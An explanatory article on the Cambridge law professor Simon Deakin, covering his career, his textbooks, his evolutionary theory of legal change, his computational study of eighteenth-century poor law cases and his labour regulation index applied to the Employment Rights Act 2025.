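# Simon Deakin: his career and his work on labour law, corporate governance, legal evolution and artificial intelligence

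## Education, posts and honours

Simon Deakin (born 1961) is Professor of Law at the University of Cambridge, a Fellow of Peterhouse college, and Director of the university's Centre for Business Research (CBR). His main subject is labour law, which covers employment contracts, dismissal, working time, trade unions and strikes. He also writes on corporate governance, the rules and practices that determine who controls a company and in whose interest they run it. He has drawn on both fields to build a theory of how legal rules change along with the economy. Since about 2019 he has applied that theory to artificial intelligence, arguing that statistical methods can reveal how law changes over time but are a poor way of deciding cases.

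British law students mostly know Deakin from two textbooks, one on labour law and one on tort. Economists and civil servants are more likely to know him through the CBR Labour Regulation Index, which scores how much each country's labour laws protect workers, year by year from 1970. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, which houses the CBR, the UK government used the index in a report on the Employment Rights Act 2025 and found that the Act would bring the protection of British workers closer to the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

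### Education and university posts

Deakin read law at Cambridge, took a first-class degree and stayed on for a doctorate in labour law. According to the Cambridge Faculty of Law's profile, *Professor Simon F Deakin*, his supervisors were Brian Napier from the law faculty and Frank Wilkinson from the Department of Applied Economics. An economist was an unusual choice of supervisor for a law thesis. Deakin and Wilkinson were still writing together in 2005, when they published *The Law of the Labour Market*.

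Deakin's 1989 thesis, *Contract, Labour Law and the Developing Employment Relationship*, won the Yorke Prize for legal writing, according to his biography at the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). The "employment relationship" is the legal tie between a working person and whoever pays for the work. How the law classifies this relationship, known as employment status, determines the person's rights. In Britain, employees have the most rights, including redundancy pay and protection against unfair dismissal, usually after a qualifying period. People whom the statutes call "workers" have fewer, including the minimum wage and paid holiday, and those in business on their own account have hardly any. Tribunals look beyond the wording of the contract to how the work is done in practice, including who controls it and whether the person may send a substitute. A courier whose contract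 describes her as an independent contractor may therefore be a worker in law and be owed holiday pay.

Deakin began to teach before he finished the thesis. He spent 1986–87 at the University of Chicago Law School as a Bigelow Fellow, a post for academics at the start of their careers. Chicago was the best-known home of law and economics, which uses the tools of economists to study legal rules, for example by asking how a rule on dismissal affects hiring, training and wages. In his later work Deakin asks such questions alongside a lawyer's questions, such as whether a particular dismissal was lawful, though much of the economics came from Cambridge colleagues such as Wilkinson.

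Cambridge Judge Business School's *Management structure of the CBR* gives the dates of Deakin's later posts. He was a lecturer at Queen Mary College, London, from 1987 to 1990, then a lecturer and later reader (the rank below professor) in the Cambridge law faculty until 2001. That year he moved to the business school as Robert Monks Professor of Corporate Governance. He returned to the law faculty as Professor of Law in 2006 and has held that chair since.

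Deakin's move to a chair in corporate governance was a smaller change than it may seem, because the subject overlaps with labour law. A takeover that leads to redundancies, for example, raises questions in both fields. Company law determines whether the directors may resist the bid and whose interests they must weigh in doing so, while labour law determines what the company owes the people who lose their jobs. Deakin had taught both employment law and company law during his eleven years in the faculty, and at the business school he could study them alongside economists and management researchers.

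He has also held several visiting posts. In the 1990s he went twice to Nantes and to the Centre for Employment and Labour Relations Law in Melbourne. He was a visiting professor of law at Columbia University in 2003 and 2008, a visiting fellow at the European University Institute in Florence in 2004, and Francqui Visiting Professor at the University of Antwerp in 2012–13. He was also Omron visiting fellow at Doshisha University in Kyoto from 2004 to 2016, a period that overlaps with his research on Japanese companies.

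### The Centre for Business Research

Deakin's empirical work involved scoring the laws of many countries over several decades, which would have been hard to do from a law faculty alone. The Centre for Business Research supplied a team to do the scoring and people who could analyse the results statistically.

The university set up the Centre for Business Research in 1994 to study what drives sustainable economic growth. It draws on departments including economics, law, geography, land economy and engineering, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *About the Centre for Business Research*. Its early reputation came from research on small firms. Alan Hughes, the economist who directed the centre from 1994 to September 2013, and his colleague Andy Cosh repeatedly surveyed several thousand small and medium-sized British businesses and put the results into a public data archive. The centre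 also came to specialise in datasets that track changes in law over time.

The centre is small, with a core staff of about 20 researchers and administrators and a wider network of nearly 100 associates, mostly former researchers and collaborators on past projects. Outside grants pay for all of its work, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Centre for Business Research*. Most of the money comes from UK sources, above all the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the public funder of British social science. The ESRC gave the centre a core grant for ten years and now supports individual projects. Other funders have included the European Union and the UK research councils for engineering and for the arts and humanities. The centre therefore has to keep winning projects, and its research agenda depends to some degree on what funders will pay for. Its advisory board has members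 from both sides of industry, including officials of the British and European trade union confederations and a director of the Chemical Industries Association, as well as a competition lawyer from Slaughter and May.

Deakin has been part of the centre since it was founded. Some of his first work there was on company law with Hughes. They wrote the chapter on economic considerations in a 1998 consultation paper on directors' duties and conflicts of interest from the Law Commissions, the official bodies that propose law reform in Britain. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's profile of Hughes, this was the first economic analysis that the Law Commissions had included in their work. In 2001, Deakin and Hughes also wrote a report on the governance of building societies, which are owned by their members, for the societies' trade association.

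Deakin was acting director from January 2005 to December 2006 and succeeded Hughes as director in 2013. Cambridge Judge Business School's listing, which includes an advisory board chair who started in 2025, still names him as director.

Between 2005 and 2010 Deakin led the centre's part in a study of "reflexive governance", funded by the European Union's research programme. The research associates included lawyers from Oxford, East Anglia and Ljubljana, and Prabirjit Sarkar, an economist from Jadavpur University in Kolkata, was a visiting fellow. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Reflexive Governance in the Public Interest (CBR project)* lists among the publications a 2009 article comparing how shareholder, creditor and worker protection had changed in several countries. The working-paper version won a prize in 2010.

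Deakin has also done a good deal of advisory work for governments, companies and trade unions. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's profile, *Professor Simon Deakin*, he did research for the Company Law Review, the inquiry that preceded Britain's Companies Act 2006, and contributed to the World Commission on the Social Dimension of Globalisation, set up by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards.

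### Honours, lectures and editorship

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected Deakin a Fellow on 29 July 2005, while he still held the business school chair. The University of Cambridge announced his election with those of two others from Cambridge, including the economic geographer Ronald Martin, who sits on the committee of management of the Centre for Business Research (CBR). In 2012 the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium gave Deakin an honorary doctorate. The CBR reported that the Cambridge students' union gave him its prize for postgraduate research supervision in 2023.

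Deakin's two research prizes came from the ECGI, which each year picks the best finance paper and the best law paper in its working-paper series. *Shareholder Protection and Stock Market Development*, which Deakin wrote with John Armour, Prabirjit Sarkar, Mathias Siems and Ajit Singh, won the €5,000 law prize in April 2009, according to ECGI's *2009 Working Paper Prizes*. *How Do Legal Rules Evolve?*, by Armour, Deakin, Priya Lele and Siems, won the same prize in May 2010, when it was named after its sponsor, the law firm Allen & Overy, according to ECGI's *2010 Working Paper Prizes*. Because these awards were for single papers by teams, they are weaker evidence of Deakin's own standing than his election to the British Academy, but they show that specialists in company law and finance took the centre's way of measuring law seriously within a few years of its first results.

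In November 2001, the year he took the corporate governance chair, Deakin gave the ILO Social Policy Lectures at the Central European University in Budapest. (The law faculty dates them to 2002, but the book of the lectures gives 2001.) He spoke about the evolution of the employment relationship, the transformation of corporate governance, social rights, and regulatory competition between countries.

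In February 2008 he gave the Tanner Lectures at Oxford, part of a series on human values (*The Tanner Lectures Vol 29*, 2011), under the title "Corporate Governance and Human Development". After the financial crisis he reworked them into a paper in which he called for an urgent reassessment of the idea that large companies should be run for shareholder value. He also gave the Mike Larkin Memorial Lecture in Cape Town (2009), the V.V. Giri Memorial Lecture in New Delhi (2013) and the Innis Christie Lecture at Dalhousie University in Canada (2015). According to The Conversation, he also gave a plenary address at the 2015 world congress of labour and social security lawyers in Cape Town.

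Deakin is editor in chief of the *Industrial Law Journal*, the leading British periodical on employment law. Oxford University Press publishes it four times a year for the Industrial Law Society, and its readers include academics, practising lawyers and industrial relations specialists, according to the Industrial Law Society's *Journal*. One of Deakin's predecessors was editor for 32 years, from 1977 to 2009, according to a tribute by the Industrial Law Society (2024). Deakin also sits on the editorial board of the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, which is rare for a law professor.

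### Books

The two textbooks have gone through many editions and several changes of co-author. Deakin wrote the eighth edition of *Markesinis & Deakin's Tort Law* (2019) with Zoe Adams, and the seventh with Basil Markesinis and Angus Johnston. The book covers the rules of tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and the academic arguments about them, with some comparative law and economics.

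English judges made most of the law of tort case by case, so it shows well how precedent works. Under the rule of precedent, courts decide like cases alike, following earlier decisions unless the facts differ in a relevant way, and much of a lawyer's skill lies in arguing about which differences are relevant. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer could sue the manufacturer for negligence, although a friend had bought the drink and she had no contract with anyone. A few years later a man who had caught dermatitis from new woollen underwear relied on that ruling and won. The judges thought it made no difference that the ginger beer came in a sealed bottle and the underwear in a paper packet. If they had thought it mattered, they would have declined to follow the earlier case, which lawyers call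 distinguishing it.

Deakin wrote earlier editions of *Deakin and Morris' Labour Law* with Gillian Morris. He wrote the seventh, published in July 2021, with Adams, Catherine Barnard and Sarah Fraser Butlin. According to the Cambridge Faculty of Law (2021), higher appellate courts in several countries have cited the book as an authority. It covers collective bargaining, international labour standards and human rights as well as statutes and cases. The seventh edition predates the Employment Rights Act 2025, so it does not cover the changes that Act made.

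The other principal books, in order of publication, are these:

- *Contracts, Co-operation, and Competition* (1997, as editor with Jonathan Michie) collects studies in economics, management and law, including one on trust between firms that do business with each other.
- *Enterprise and Community* (1997, with Alan Hughes) is a collection on new directions in corporate governance.
- *Renewing Labour Market Institutions* is the short book, 99 pages long, of the Budapest lectures.
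- *The Law of the Labour Market* (2005, with Frank Wilkinson) traces how the contract of employment developed as Britain industrialised.
- *Hedge Fund Activism in Japan* (2012, with John Buchanan and Dominic Chai) looks at what happened when activist investors pressed Japanese companies to put shareholders first.
- *Is Law Computable?* (2020, as editor with Christopher Markou) brings together essays on law and artificial intelligence.

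That last book depends on two ideas from computing. In machine learning, a computer fits a statistical model to examples instead of following rules written by hand. To predict the outcome of dismissal claims, for example, a programmer gives the computer several thousand past cases with their results, but no definition of a fair dismissal. The program attaches a numerical weight to each feature of a case, such as the length of service or whether there was a warning, compares its predictions with the real results, and adjusts the weights until the errors are small. It can then estimate the probability that the employee will win a new claim.

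Natural language processing (NLP) uses computers to find patterns in text. The simplest methods count words. A researcher with two centuries of judgments could use them to plot when judges replaced "servant" with "employee". Other methods turn each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. The researcher can then check whether the contexts in which "employee" appears have changed from one decade to the next.

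## How labour law evolves with the economy

### Where the contract of employment came from

In *The Law of the Labour Market*, Deakin and Wilkinson (2005) argue that the way Britain industrialised, and the kind of welfare state it later built, shaped the contract of employment itself. Their account differs from the familiar view that employers and workers first struck their own bargains under the general law of contract, and that in the twentieth century the welfare state added rules on injury, insurance and dismissal from outside. Deakin had already set out much of the legal history in *The Contract of Employment* (2001), where he dates the modern contract to the middle of the twentieth century and attributes it as much to Parliament as to the judges.

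In the old urban trades, guilds controlled who could work. Under the Statute of Artificers of 1563, nobody could carry on a listed trade without a seven-year apprenticeship. In 1689 a court convicted a merchant who had employed clothworkers in his house for a month, because he had never qualified in the trade himself. On that reading of the statute, an outside investor could hardly own a factory. But in 1756 judges allowed an unqualified investor to become an employer by going into partnership with a qualified man, and the apprenticeship rules had little force left by the time Parliament repealed them in 1813.

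Outside the guilds, the poor law mattered more. Each parish taxed its property holders to support people who could not support themselves, but it owed this relief only to those who had a "settlement" there. Under Acts of 1691 and 1697, an unmarried servant who was hired for a year and served the full year gained a settlement in the parish where he worked, which lawyers called a settlement by hiring. A servant who fell ill or lost his job before gaining one could be forced to move to another parish, such as the one where he was born. Under a yearly hiring, the master had to keep the servant through the slack seasons and pay for medical help.

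At first, judges read the Acts generously. They inferred a contract for a year from a year's continuous work, and overlooked absences through illness or with the master's permission. From the 1780s they became stricter. If a master paid weekly, they tended to treat the hiring as weekly. They also made more use of the "exceptive hiring" rule, under which a servant gained no settlement if the contract left him any time of his own, because the master then lacked full control. Mill hands and coal miners lost their claims on this ground because their hours, though long, were fixed. Parliament abolished settlement by hiring in 1834. Deakin traces two lasting features of employment law to these cases: the worker's open-ended duty of obedience and the employer's freedom to lay people off without supporting them.

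Meanwhile Parliament had been strengthening the criminal law of work. Under a series of Master and Servant Acts that began in 1747, magistrates could dock a disobedient worker's wages or send him to prison, from 1823 for up to three months. The courts had no settled idea of an employee at this time. For example, the Truck Acts protected workers' wages, but the judges held that "butty" workers, who were subcontractors in the coal mines, were independent and so not covered. Under the Master and Servant Acts, they held that the same men were servants, whom magistrates could punish.

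Parliament repealed the last of these Acts in 1875, but under the Employers and Workmen Act of that year courts could still set an employer's damages against a worker's wages, or order him to finish his contract with his reluctant consent. Trade unions got round this by bargaining for very short notice periods, sometimes a day or even an hour, which left courts hardly any unexpired contract to enforce. Short notice also let workers strike without breaking their contracts. Many unions saw the individual contract as an instrument of discipline. Collective agreements settled pay and disputes instead, and the law of the individual contract stayed underdeveloped.

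Social insurance finally required a single definition of an employee. Under the early schemes for injured and unemployed workers, judges asked whether the employer controlled how a person did the job, a test they took from an obscure tax case about a live-in servant. They used it to exclude managers and professionals, as well as foremen who hired their own gangs. The National Insurance Act 1946 put everyone with a contract of service into one class of contributor, whatever their pay or rank, and the self-employed into another. Tax law and the employment protection statutes of the 1960s and after adopted the same division. The modern law of employment status began with this division, and the category of "worker", which includes some of the self-employed, was added later.

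Deakin draws this history from statutes, treatises and reported cases. He concedes that reported cases are a poor sample of what went on in workplaces, but he values them because they survived and influenced later law. They are good evidence of how judges' concepts changed, but it is harder to tell from them why, so he needs a theory to explain the change.

### Variation, selection and retention

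The theory is that law changes in roughly the way species do. Deakin gave an early version in *Evolution for Our Time* (2002) and a fuller one in *Law as Evolution, Evolution as Social Order* (2015). It has three steps:

1. *Variation.* New kinds of dispute reach the courts, existing rules do not quite fit them, and judges decide them in different ways.
2. *Selection.* Litigants challenge some of the resulting rules and leave others alone. Later courts follow some and narrow or abandon the rest.
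3. *Retention.* Through precedent, the rules that survive carry over into new cases, together with the legal concepts behind them. The cycle then starts again.

Deakin's main example is the ginger beer case of 1932. Until then a manufacturer was generally not liable to anyone who had not bought from him, unless the product was dangerous in itself, like a loaded gun. The House of Lords changed this by three votes to two. In evolutionary terms the decision was only a variation, and later judges decided what became of it. They kept the manufacturer's liability for injuries but cut back Lord Atkin's much wider principle of a duty to one's "neighbour", especially where the loss was purely financial. Deakin suggests that manufacturers' liability lasted because it suited an economy of large industrial firms, which could control the risks of production and insure against them. The timing was partly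 luck, since the Glasgow law firm that brought the case had earlier tried and failed to get the question before the higher courts.

The idea that litigation selects legal rules comes from two American papers published in 1977, one by Paul Rubin and the other by George Priest. Priest assumed that judges decide at random, but argued that the law should still improve because a rule that imposes heavy costs gives people more to fight over. Such a rule comes back to court more often, so there are more chances to replace it.

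Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose there are 100 points of law, each with either a costly rule or a cheap one. Every year litigants challenge one in five of the costly rules and one in twenty of the cheap ones, and judges are equally likely to keep a challenged rule or replace it with the other kind. Whatever the starting mix, the number of costly rules drifts towards 20, so most rules end up cheap even though no judge is trying to bring that about. At that level, litigants challenge four costly rules and four cheap ones a year, and judges replace two of each on average.

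Deakin accepts the mechanism but disputes that it makes the law efficient. One problem is that judges who follow precedent do not decide at random, though he considers this the least serious, since the model works as long as decisions vary somewhat. A more serious problem is that people go to court to reduce their own costs, which may differ from the costs to society. A rule on accidents might cost insurers a good deal but save victims even more. Insurers are often in court, while most victims go once in their lives, so insurers are more likely to keep challenging the rule. Deakin therefore expects the common law to shift towards the interests of rich and frequent litigants.

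He also argues that Priest left out retention. In Priest's model, courts can produce any number of new rules, and litigation selects among them. In practice, judges have to justify a new rule in the language of earlier cases, which limits their choice, and a bad rule can last for generations because so much else depends on it. Parliament then has to correct it. Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, makes a different criticism, that Rubin and Priest looked only at litigants' demand for rules and neglected the conditions in which courts supply them.

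Deakin based his account of retention on systems theory, particularly that of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, and in *Legal Evolution* (2011) he tried to combine it with the economic approach. Systems theorists describe law as "operationally closed", meaning that only legal reasons count within it, but also "cognitively open", meaning that outside events still influence it indirectly. A judge in the 1790s might know that the cost of poor relief was rising. He could not refuse a settlement on that ground, but he could hold that weekly wages pointed to a weekly hiring. Economic pressure thus affects the law through legal reasoning. Concepts such as "service" or "duty of care" act like genes in this scheme, changing slowly while the rules built on them change faster. Law can also influence the economy, and Deakin calls this two-way process coevolution.

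This makes the theory more realistic than Priest's but harder to refute. If law adapts only loosely, after an unknown delay, and sometimes gets stuck, almost any history is consistent with it. Deakin asked in 2015 how one might test the claim, and left the question open.

### The poor law study

Cases on settlement by hiring offered a way to test part of it. They were typically disputes between two parishes over which had to support a pauper, so the litigants had an obvious financial motive. There are also good economic data for the period. In *Exploring Computational Approaches to Law* (2026), Deakin and Linda Shuku, a researcher at the CBR, asked whether the judges' language shifted with the economy, and in particular whether judges became stricter when relief grew more expensive. The study first appeared in the *Journal of Law and Society* in March 2025.

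Deakin and Shuku collected about 260 cases from the indexes of two old poor law treatises, and had 243 left after removing duplicates and cases that raised no relevant point of law. These are all reported decisions from 1691 to 1834, mostly of the Court of King's Bench. Deakin and Shuku accept that they may not be typical of all settlement disputes, but argue that they come close to being the full set of legally important ones, because reporters and treatise writers picked cases for their value as precedents. That is a fair answer for a study of how legal doctrine changed, but it leaves open what magistrates did in the many unreported cases.

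After scanning and correcting the texts, the researchers labelled each decision "liberal" if it widened the idea of a yearly hiring and "restrictive" if it narrowed it. The labels are their own, applied two or three centuries later, although a judge in 1737 did say that the settlement Acts "ought to receive a liberal Construction". A liberal ruling did not always help the pauper, because it could mean his removal to a parish where he had last served a full year decades before.

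They then built a second measure by adapting an existing sentiment dictionary of about 11,000 English words to the poor law. Words typical of liberal decisions, such as "continue", "served" and "whole", scored +1. Words typical of restrictive decisions, such as "absent", "dissolved" and "misconduct", scored −1, and common terms such as "master", "pauper" and "year" scored 0. A program then added words that appear in similar contexts to the liberal or restrictive words, scoring them +0.75 (such as "remaining") or −0.75 (such as "fraudulent").

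An invented sentence illustrates the scoring: "The pauper served the whole year, remaining with her master, and was absent once." "Served" and "whole" add 1 each, "remaining" adds 0.75 and "absent" subtracts 1. The other words score zero, so the simple total is +1.75. The actual software also takes account of neighbouring words. In "not absent", the sign of "absent" would flip, and a word like "entirely" strengthens the score of the word it modifies.

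The two measures are less independent than they look, because the researchers chose which words to score partly by checking which ones appeared in decisions they had already labelled. Their knowledge of the law helped them avoid some mistakes. They scored "discharge" as liberal, for example, because at the time it implied that a master needed a reason to dismiss. But they scored the facts of each case and the arguments of counsel as well as the judgment, so a run of disputes about insolent servants could lower the score even if the judges' attitude had not changed.

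By this score, the language was fairly restrictive at the start of the period, most liberal in the 1740s and again around 1780, and increasingly restrictive from the 1780s. It varied a good deal after 1800 and became markedly more restrictive in the 1820s. This broadly matches what Deakin had found by reading the cases.

Deakin and Shuku used two kinds of regression to compare the cases with the economy, concentrating on the century after 1700. The first, a probit model, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a year had more restrictive decisions than liberal ones. They gave the few tied years the previous year's label. The second, ordinary least squares (OLS), fits a straight-line relationship between the economic figures and the language score.

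| When this goes up | Probit: a restrictive year is | OLS: the language is |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita | less likely (not statistically significant) | more liberal |
| Real wages | less likely (not statistically significant) | more liberal (weak evidence) |
| Cost of living | more likely | more restrictive |
| Grain prices | more likely | more liberal |
| Recession or lost output | – | more restrictive (weak evidence) |

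Most of the signs are as the theory predicts, with hard times linked to restrictive decisions. The exception is grain prices, whose sign changes between the models. Deakin and Shuku suggest that high grain prices may sometimes have reflected a growing economy, in which parishes were more willing to take in migrant workers. That may be right, but they first treated high grain prices as a measure of hardship and offered this explanation only after seeing the result. The result for the cost of living is not entirely secure either. When they compared it with the language score on its own, a higher cost of living went with more liberal language, and the expected sign appeared only in the regression.

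They call their answer "a qualified 'yes'". As evidence that the economy influenced the courts and not the reverse, they note that the results are similar when they use the previous year's economic figures. This helps a little, but enclosure and the move to factory work went on for decades, and such a slow trend could produce the same correlation with or without a one-year delay. The study also does not directly test the link to relief spending, since the regressions use prices, wages and output as stand-ins for it.

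The role of litigation is the least certain part. If parishes drove the change by going to court more often when money was short, there should have been more cases in bad years. Deakin and Shuku cite other historians' evidence that poor law litigation grew in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, but in their own dataset the number of cases per year does not follow economic conditions. Reported cases may be a poor measure of how much litigation there was. Still, the results would look much the same if judges had shared the ratepayers' worries and needed no pressure from litigants.

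A further puzzle is that hard times should have given both sides a reason to fight, since whatever one parish saved by winning, another had to pay. Deakin's amendment to Priest suggests the most likely answer. The parishes that attracted migrant workers, and so stood to gain from a narrow rule, were often the wealthier farming and manufacturing ones, and by the later eighteenth century they were organising removals systematically. If they could also afford more and better litigation, the law would tend to move in their favour. This remains a conjecture because the study contains no data on what each parish spent in court.

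If the correlation is causal, the courts made downturns worse for the poor by narrowing the right to relief just when more people needed it. Economists would call this response pro-cyclical.

### Workmen's compensation

Deakin and Shuku have since turned to about 900 cases from 1907 to 1947 on compensation for accidents at work. An injured person had to show that he was a "workman" and that the accident arose "out of and in the course of" his employment. As in the poor law, a judge could widen or narrow the right by how he read a few words. The Centre for Business Research's *Computational Analysis of Historical Poor Law and Workmen's Compensation Cases* describes much the same method, with hand-labelled outcomes and a scored dictionary. The plan also includes BERT, a language model that represents each word according to the sentence around it, so it may work better for words whose meaning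 depends on context.

The researchers presented the first results at Strathclyde University in June 2025, and the results also appear in the Centre for Business Research's *Annual Report* (2026). Judges again decided more restrictively in recessions. English and Scottish judges behaved alike, while the Irish cases followed a somewhat different trend. Decisions also became more uniform over the life of the legislation, as one would expect if precedent preserves the interpretations that survive selection. The researchers take this uniformity as a sign that the meanings of the key terms had settled.

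The result on strikes does not fit the theory well. The researchers had expected judges to be more generous when strikes were increasing and stricter when they were declining, but found that judges were stricter in periods of worker militancy. Perhaps strikes alarmed the judges more than they strengthened the claimants, but the Centre for Business Research offers no explanation and calls the analysis exploratory. It has given no regression figures for this phase. Its list of working papers on EconPapers, updated on 27 June 2026, includes the poor law study but nothing yet on workmen's compensation.

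## Measuring labour law and company law

Deakin was giving modern statutes numerical scores long before he and Shuku scored the poor law judgments. Economists had argued for decades about whether job protection causes unemployment. To test this, they needed to know how much protection each country's law gave and when it changed. The CBR Labour Regulation Index, which Deakin's team has developed since the mid-2000s, provides that information for 117 countries, which together produce over 95% of the world's output.

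The index has 40 indicators in five areas of labour law. Eight are on employment status and forms of work such as part-time, fixed-term and agency jobs. Seven are on working time, nine on dismissal, seven on employee representation, and nine on strikes and other industrial action. The researchers score each country from 0 to 1 on every indicator for each year since 1970, with higher scores for more protection. A country's overall score is the average of all 40.

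### From statute to score

The researchers follow a written template, which is reprinted in an annex to *Assessing the legal and economic implications of the Employment Rights Act 2025* (Carter, Deakin and colleagues, 2026). Indicator 18, one of the simplest, measures how long people must work for an employer before they gain general protection against unfair dismissal. No qualifying period scores 1, three years or more scores 0, and the score falls in a straight line between the two. British law has required two years since 2012. That is 24 of the 36 months, so the score is 12/36, or 0.33. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts the period to six months from January 2027, which raises the score to 30/36, or 0.83.

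Most indicators need more judgement. On Indicator 1, employment status, a country scores 0 if the parties can simply declare that the worker is self-employed, 0.5 if the worker's status depends on the nature of the contract, and 1 if the law imposes employee status whenever certain facts are present. Britain scored 0.5 for most of the period. The team raised this to 0.75 in 2021, when the Supreme Court looked past the wording of Uber's contracts and held that its drivers were workers. The team returned it to 0.5 after the court took a more formal approach to Deliveroo's riders in 2023. Another lawyer might have changed the score by less, or waited for more cases.

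To keep such choices consistent, a second researcher reviews each country's scores and the whole team compares them at the end. A published sourcebook explains every score, so readers can identify exactly where they disagree. The graduated scale also captures more detail than the best-known earlier index, by the lawyer Juan Botero and colleagues (2004), which mostly recorded whether a country had a given law.

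The scores cover only the law as written. A country with strict dismissal law but no working tribunals scores as highly as one with equally strict law that employers obey. Deakin argues in defence that economists can combine the index with separate measures of enforcement, such as the World Bank's rule of law index, to distinguish the effects of the law's content from those of its enforcement. This works better for comparing countries than for judging a single Act, because a national rule of law score is too coarse to show whether British employers obey a particular rule.

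The team also publishes the scores without weights, and leaves users to add them where they have good reason. It argues that few labour laws work in isolation. Protection against dismissal, for instance, depends on the qualifying period, the standard of fairness and the remedy together. But a plain average is itself a choice to give every rule equal weight. The qualifying period, which determines whether millions of people can bring a claim, counts as much as the rule on lockouts.

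### The Employment Rights Act 2025

The Department for Business and Trade published the assessment of the Act on 7 January 2026, three weeks after the Act became law. Christine Carter, Deakin and Kamelia Pourkermani, the Cambridge researchers who maintain the index, wrote the assessment with Conor McCormack, an official at the department. There is good reason to check the scores, because the researchers were applying their own index and McCormack was helping to assess his own department's policy. Readers can check them using the published template.

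The team went through the Act section by section and changed Britain's score on five of the 40 indicators:

| Indicator | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying period for unfair dismissal | 0.33 | 0.83 | +0.50 |
| Permitted reasons for dismissal | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Informing and consulting workers | 0.33 | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| Extending collective agreements to other employers | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
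| Equal treatment of agency workers | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.05 |

The changes add up to 0.99. Dividing by 40 gives a rise of about 0.025 in the overall score, or roughly 5%. Half of the rise comes from the shorter qualifying period, whose score is also the easiest to verify.

Some of the other changes are debatable. Carter and colleagues award 0.1 for new bodies that will set pay in social care and for school support staff, but accept that the score could arguably have stayed at 0, since the rest of the economy has nothing similar. The rise for consultation is harder to follow, because the template reserves 0.5 for laws that can require a works council (a standing committee of employees), and the Act contains no such requirement. Without these two changes, the overall rise would be about 0.018.

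On the team's figures, the Act closes about a sixth of the gap in protection between Britain and the average of the other 37 OECD countries. The gap was 0.16 in 2025 and will be 0.13 once the Act is fully in force. At the end of the 1970s it was 0.01. The increase in protection is about as large as those of the mid-1970s and late 1990s, but smaller than the fall in the early 1980s.

Much of the Act falls outside the index, so the team built extra indices for zero-hours contracts, for paternity, parental and bereavement leave, and for trade union rights, and scored Britain and 13 other OECD countries on them. Britain comes out above average on zero-hours contracts and leave, and about average on union rights. The choice of topics favours Britain, because the team picked them to match the Act, which Britain had just passed.

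Other changes do not affect the scores. The Act sets up a Fair Work Agency to enforce employment rights and doubles the time limit for tribunal claims to six months, but the index does not cover enforcement. The Act also removes the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal, but the score for remedies stays the same because that indicator measures how far the law lets dismissed workers get their jobs back.

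### Estimating the effect on jobs

Carter and colleagues also estimated the Act's effect on employment. They began with British figures since 1970 for labour law, employment, productivity, investment, GDP and the share of national income that goes to workers. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts each of these six from the previous year's values of all of them. If last year's labour law score improves the prediction of this year's employment, economists say that the law "Granger-causes" employment. It did so here, with a p-value of 0.026, which means that if past law were no help in predicting employment, a result this strong would occur by chance about once in 40 times.

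The equations were then used to estimate the effect of a single increase in the score. An increase of 0.074, one standard deviation of the British score over the period, raised predicted employment by about 0.24% by the end of the first year. The Act's increase of 0.025 is about a third of that, so the predicted gain is about 0.08%, which is rounded up to 0.1% in the paper's summary. With some 34 million people in work in Britain, a 0.08% gain would be about 27,000 jobs.

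Such a precise figure calls for caution because Granger causality means only that one series helps to predict another. A government might strengthen labour law because it expects employment to rise. When the team allowed for lags of up to four years instead of one, the link from law to employment weakened (p = 0.09), and economic conditions became a strong predictor of the law.

The forecast also treats every rise of 0.025 in the score as equivalent, whichever area of law it comes from. When the team analysed each area separately, the clearest gains in employment came from working time law, which the Act hardly touches. The evidence for laws on employee representation was weaker. Dismissal law, which accounts for two-thirds of the Act's effect on the score, had a negative estimated effect on employment, although the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The forecast therefore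 depends largely on the estimated effects of a different kind of law from the one the Act mainly changes.

The team also compared all 38 OECD countries from 1990 to 2024. A panel model of this kind follows many countries over time and estimates whether employment is higher when the law is more protective, allowing for lasting differences between countries. Here, a change the size of the Act went with about 1% more employment, twelve times the British estimate, and with 7.7% higher productivity. (The paper calls these percentage points, but because the model uses logarithms they are percentages of the existing level.)

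A productivity gain of 7.7% would equal many years of growth at Britain's recent rate, which is far too much to attribute to one Act. The estimate is probably so large because productivity and labour protection have both risen across the OECD since 1990, and the model, as the paper describes it, cannot separate the two trends. Working time fits this explanation, since it is the only area in which protection fell over the period and the only one in which more protection went with lower employment. Carter and colleagues suggest instead that relaxing strict limits on hours may have helped employers, but they warn that the panel results show association and not cause.

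The British estimate is thus better evidence against large job losses than for a gain of any particular size. Protection might help because employers who cannot easily dismiss people may recruit more carefully and train their staff better, and people with secure jobs may be more willing to share what they know. Carter and colleagues also cite a 2020 review by Emiliano Brancaccio and colleagues of 53 papers on employment protection. Of the peer-reviewed papers, 28% supported the view that such laws cause unemployment, while 51% found no harm or some benefit.

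### Too much protection or too little

Free-market economists tend to agree with the 28%. In *Liberating the Labour Market*, a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, Shackleton (2025) argues that employers who risk a tribunal claim will be more cautious about hiring and will use more temporary and agency staff, and that people trying to get their first job would suffer most. Shackleton cites Spain, where job protection led to many more temporary contracts, mostly for younger and less experienced workers. In Britain, tribunals awarded compensation for unfair dismissal in only 650 cases in the year to March 2024, out of roughly 25,000 claims a year, but in many of the other cases employers had to pay a settlement, or at least pay lawyers and spend management time on the claim.

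He also quotes the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, which had not yet costed the plans but expected them to have "material and probably net negative economic impacts on employment, prices and productivity".

Shackleton was writing in July 2025, when the Bill still included protection from the first day in a job. Under the final Act, protection starts after six months, which gives employers time to try people out and partly weakens his objection. He also does not estimate how many jobs would be lost. His point about who would lose out is harder to dismiss, because Carter and colleagues looked at employment in the whole economy, where a small overall gain could coincide with fewer openings for young people.

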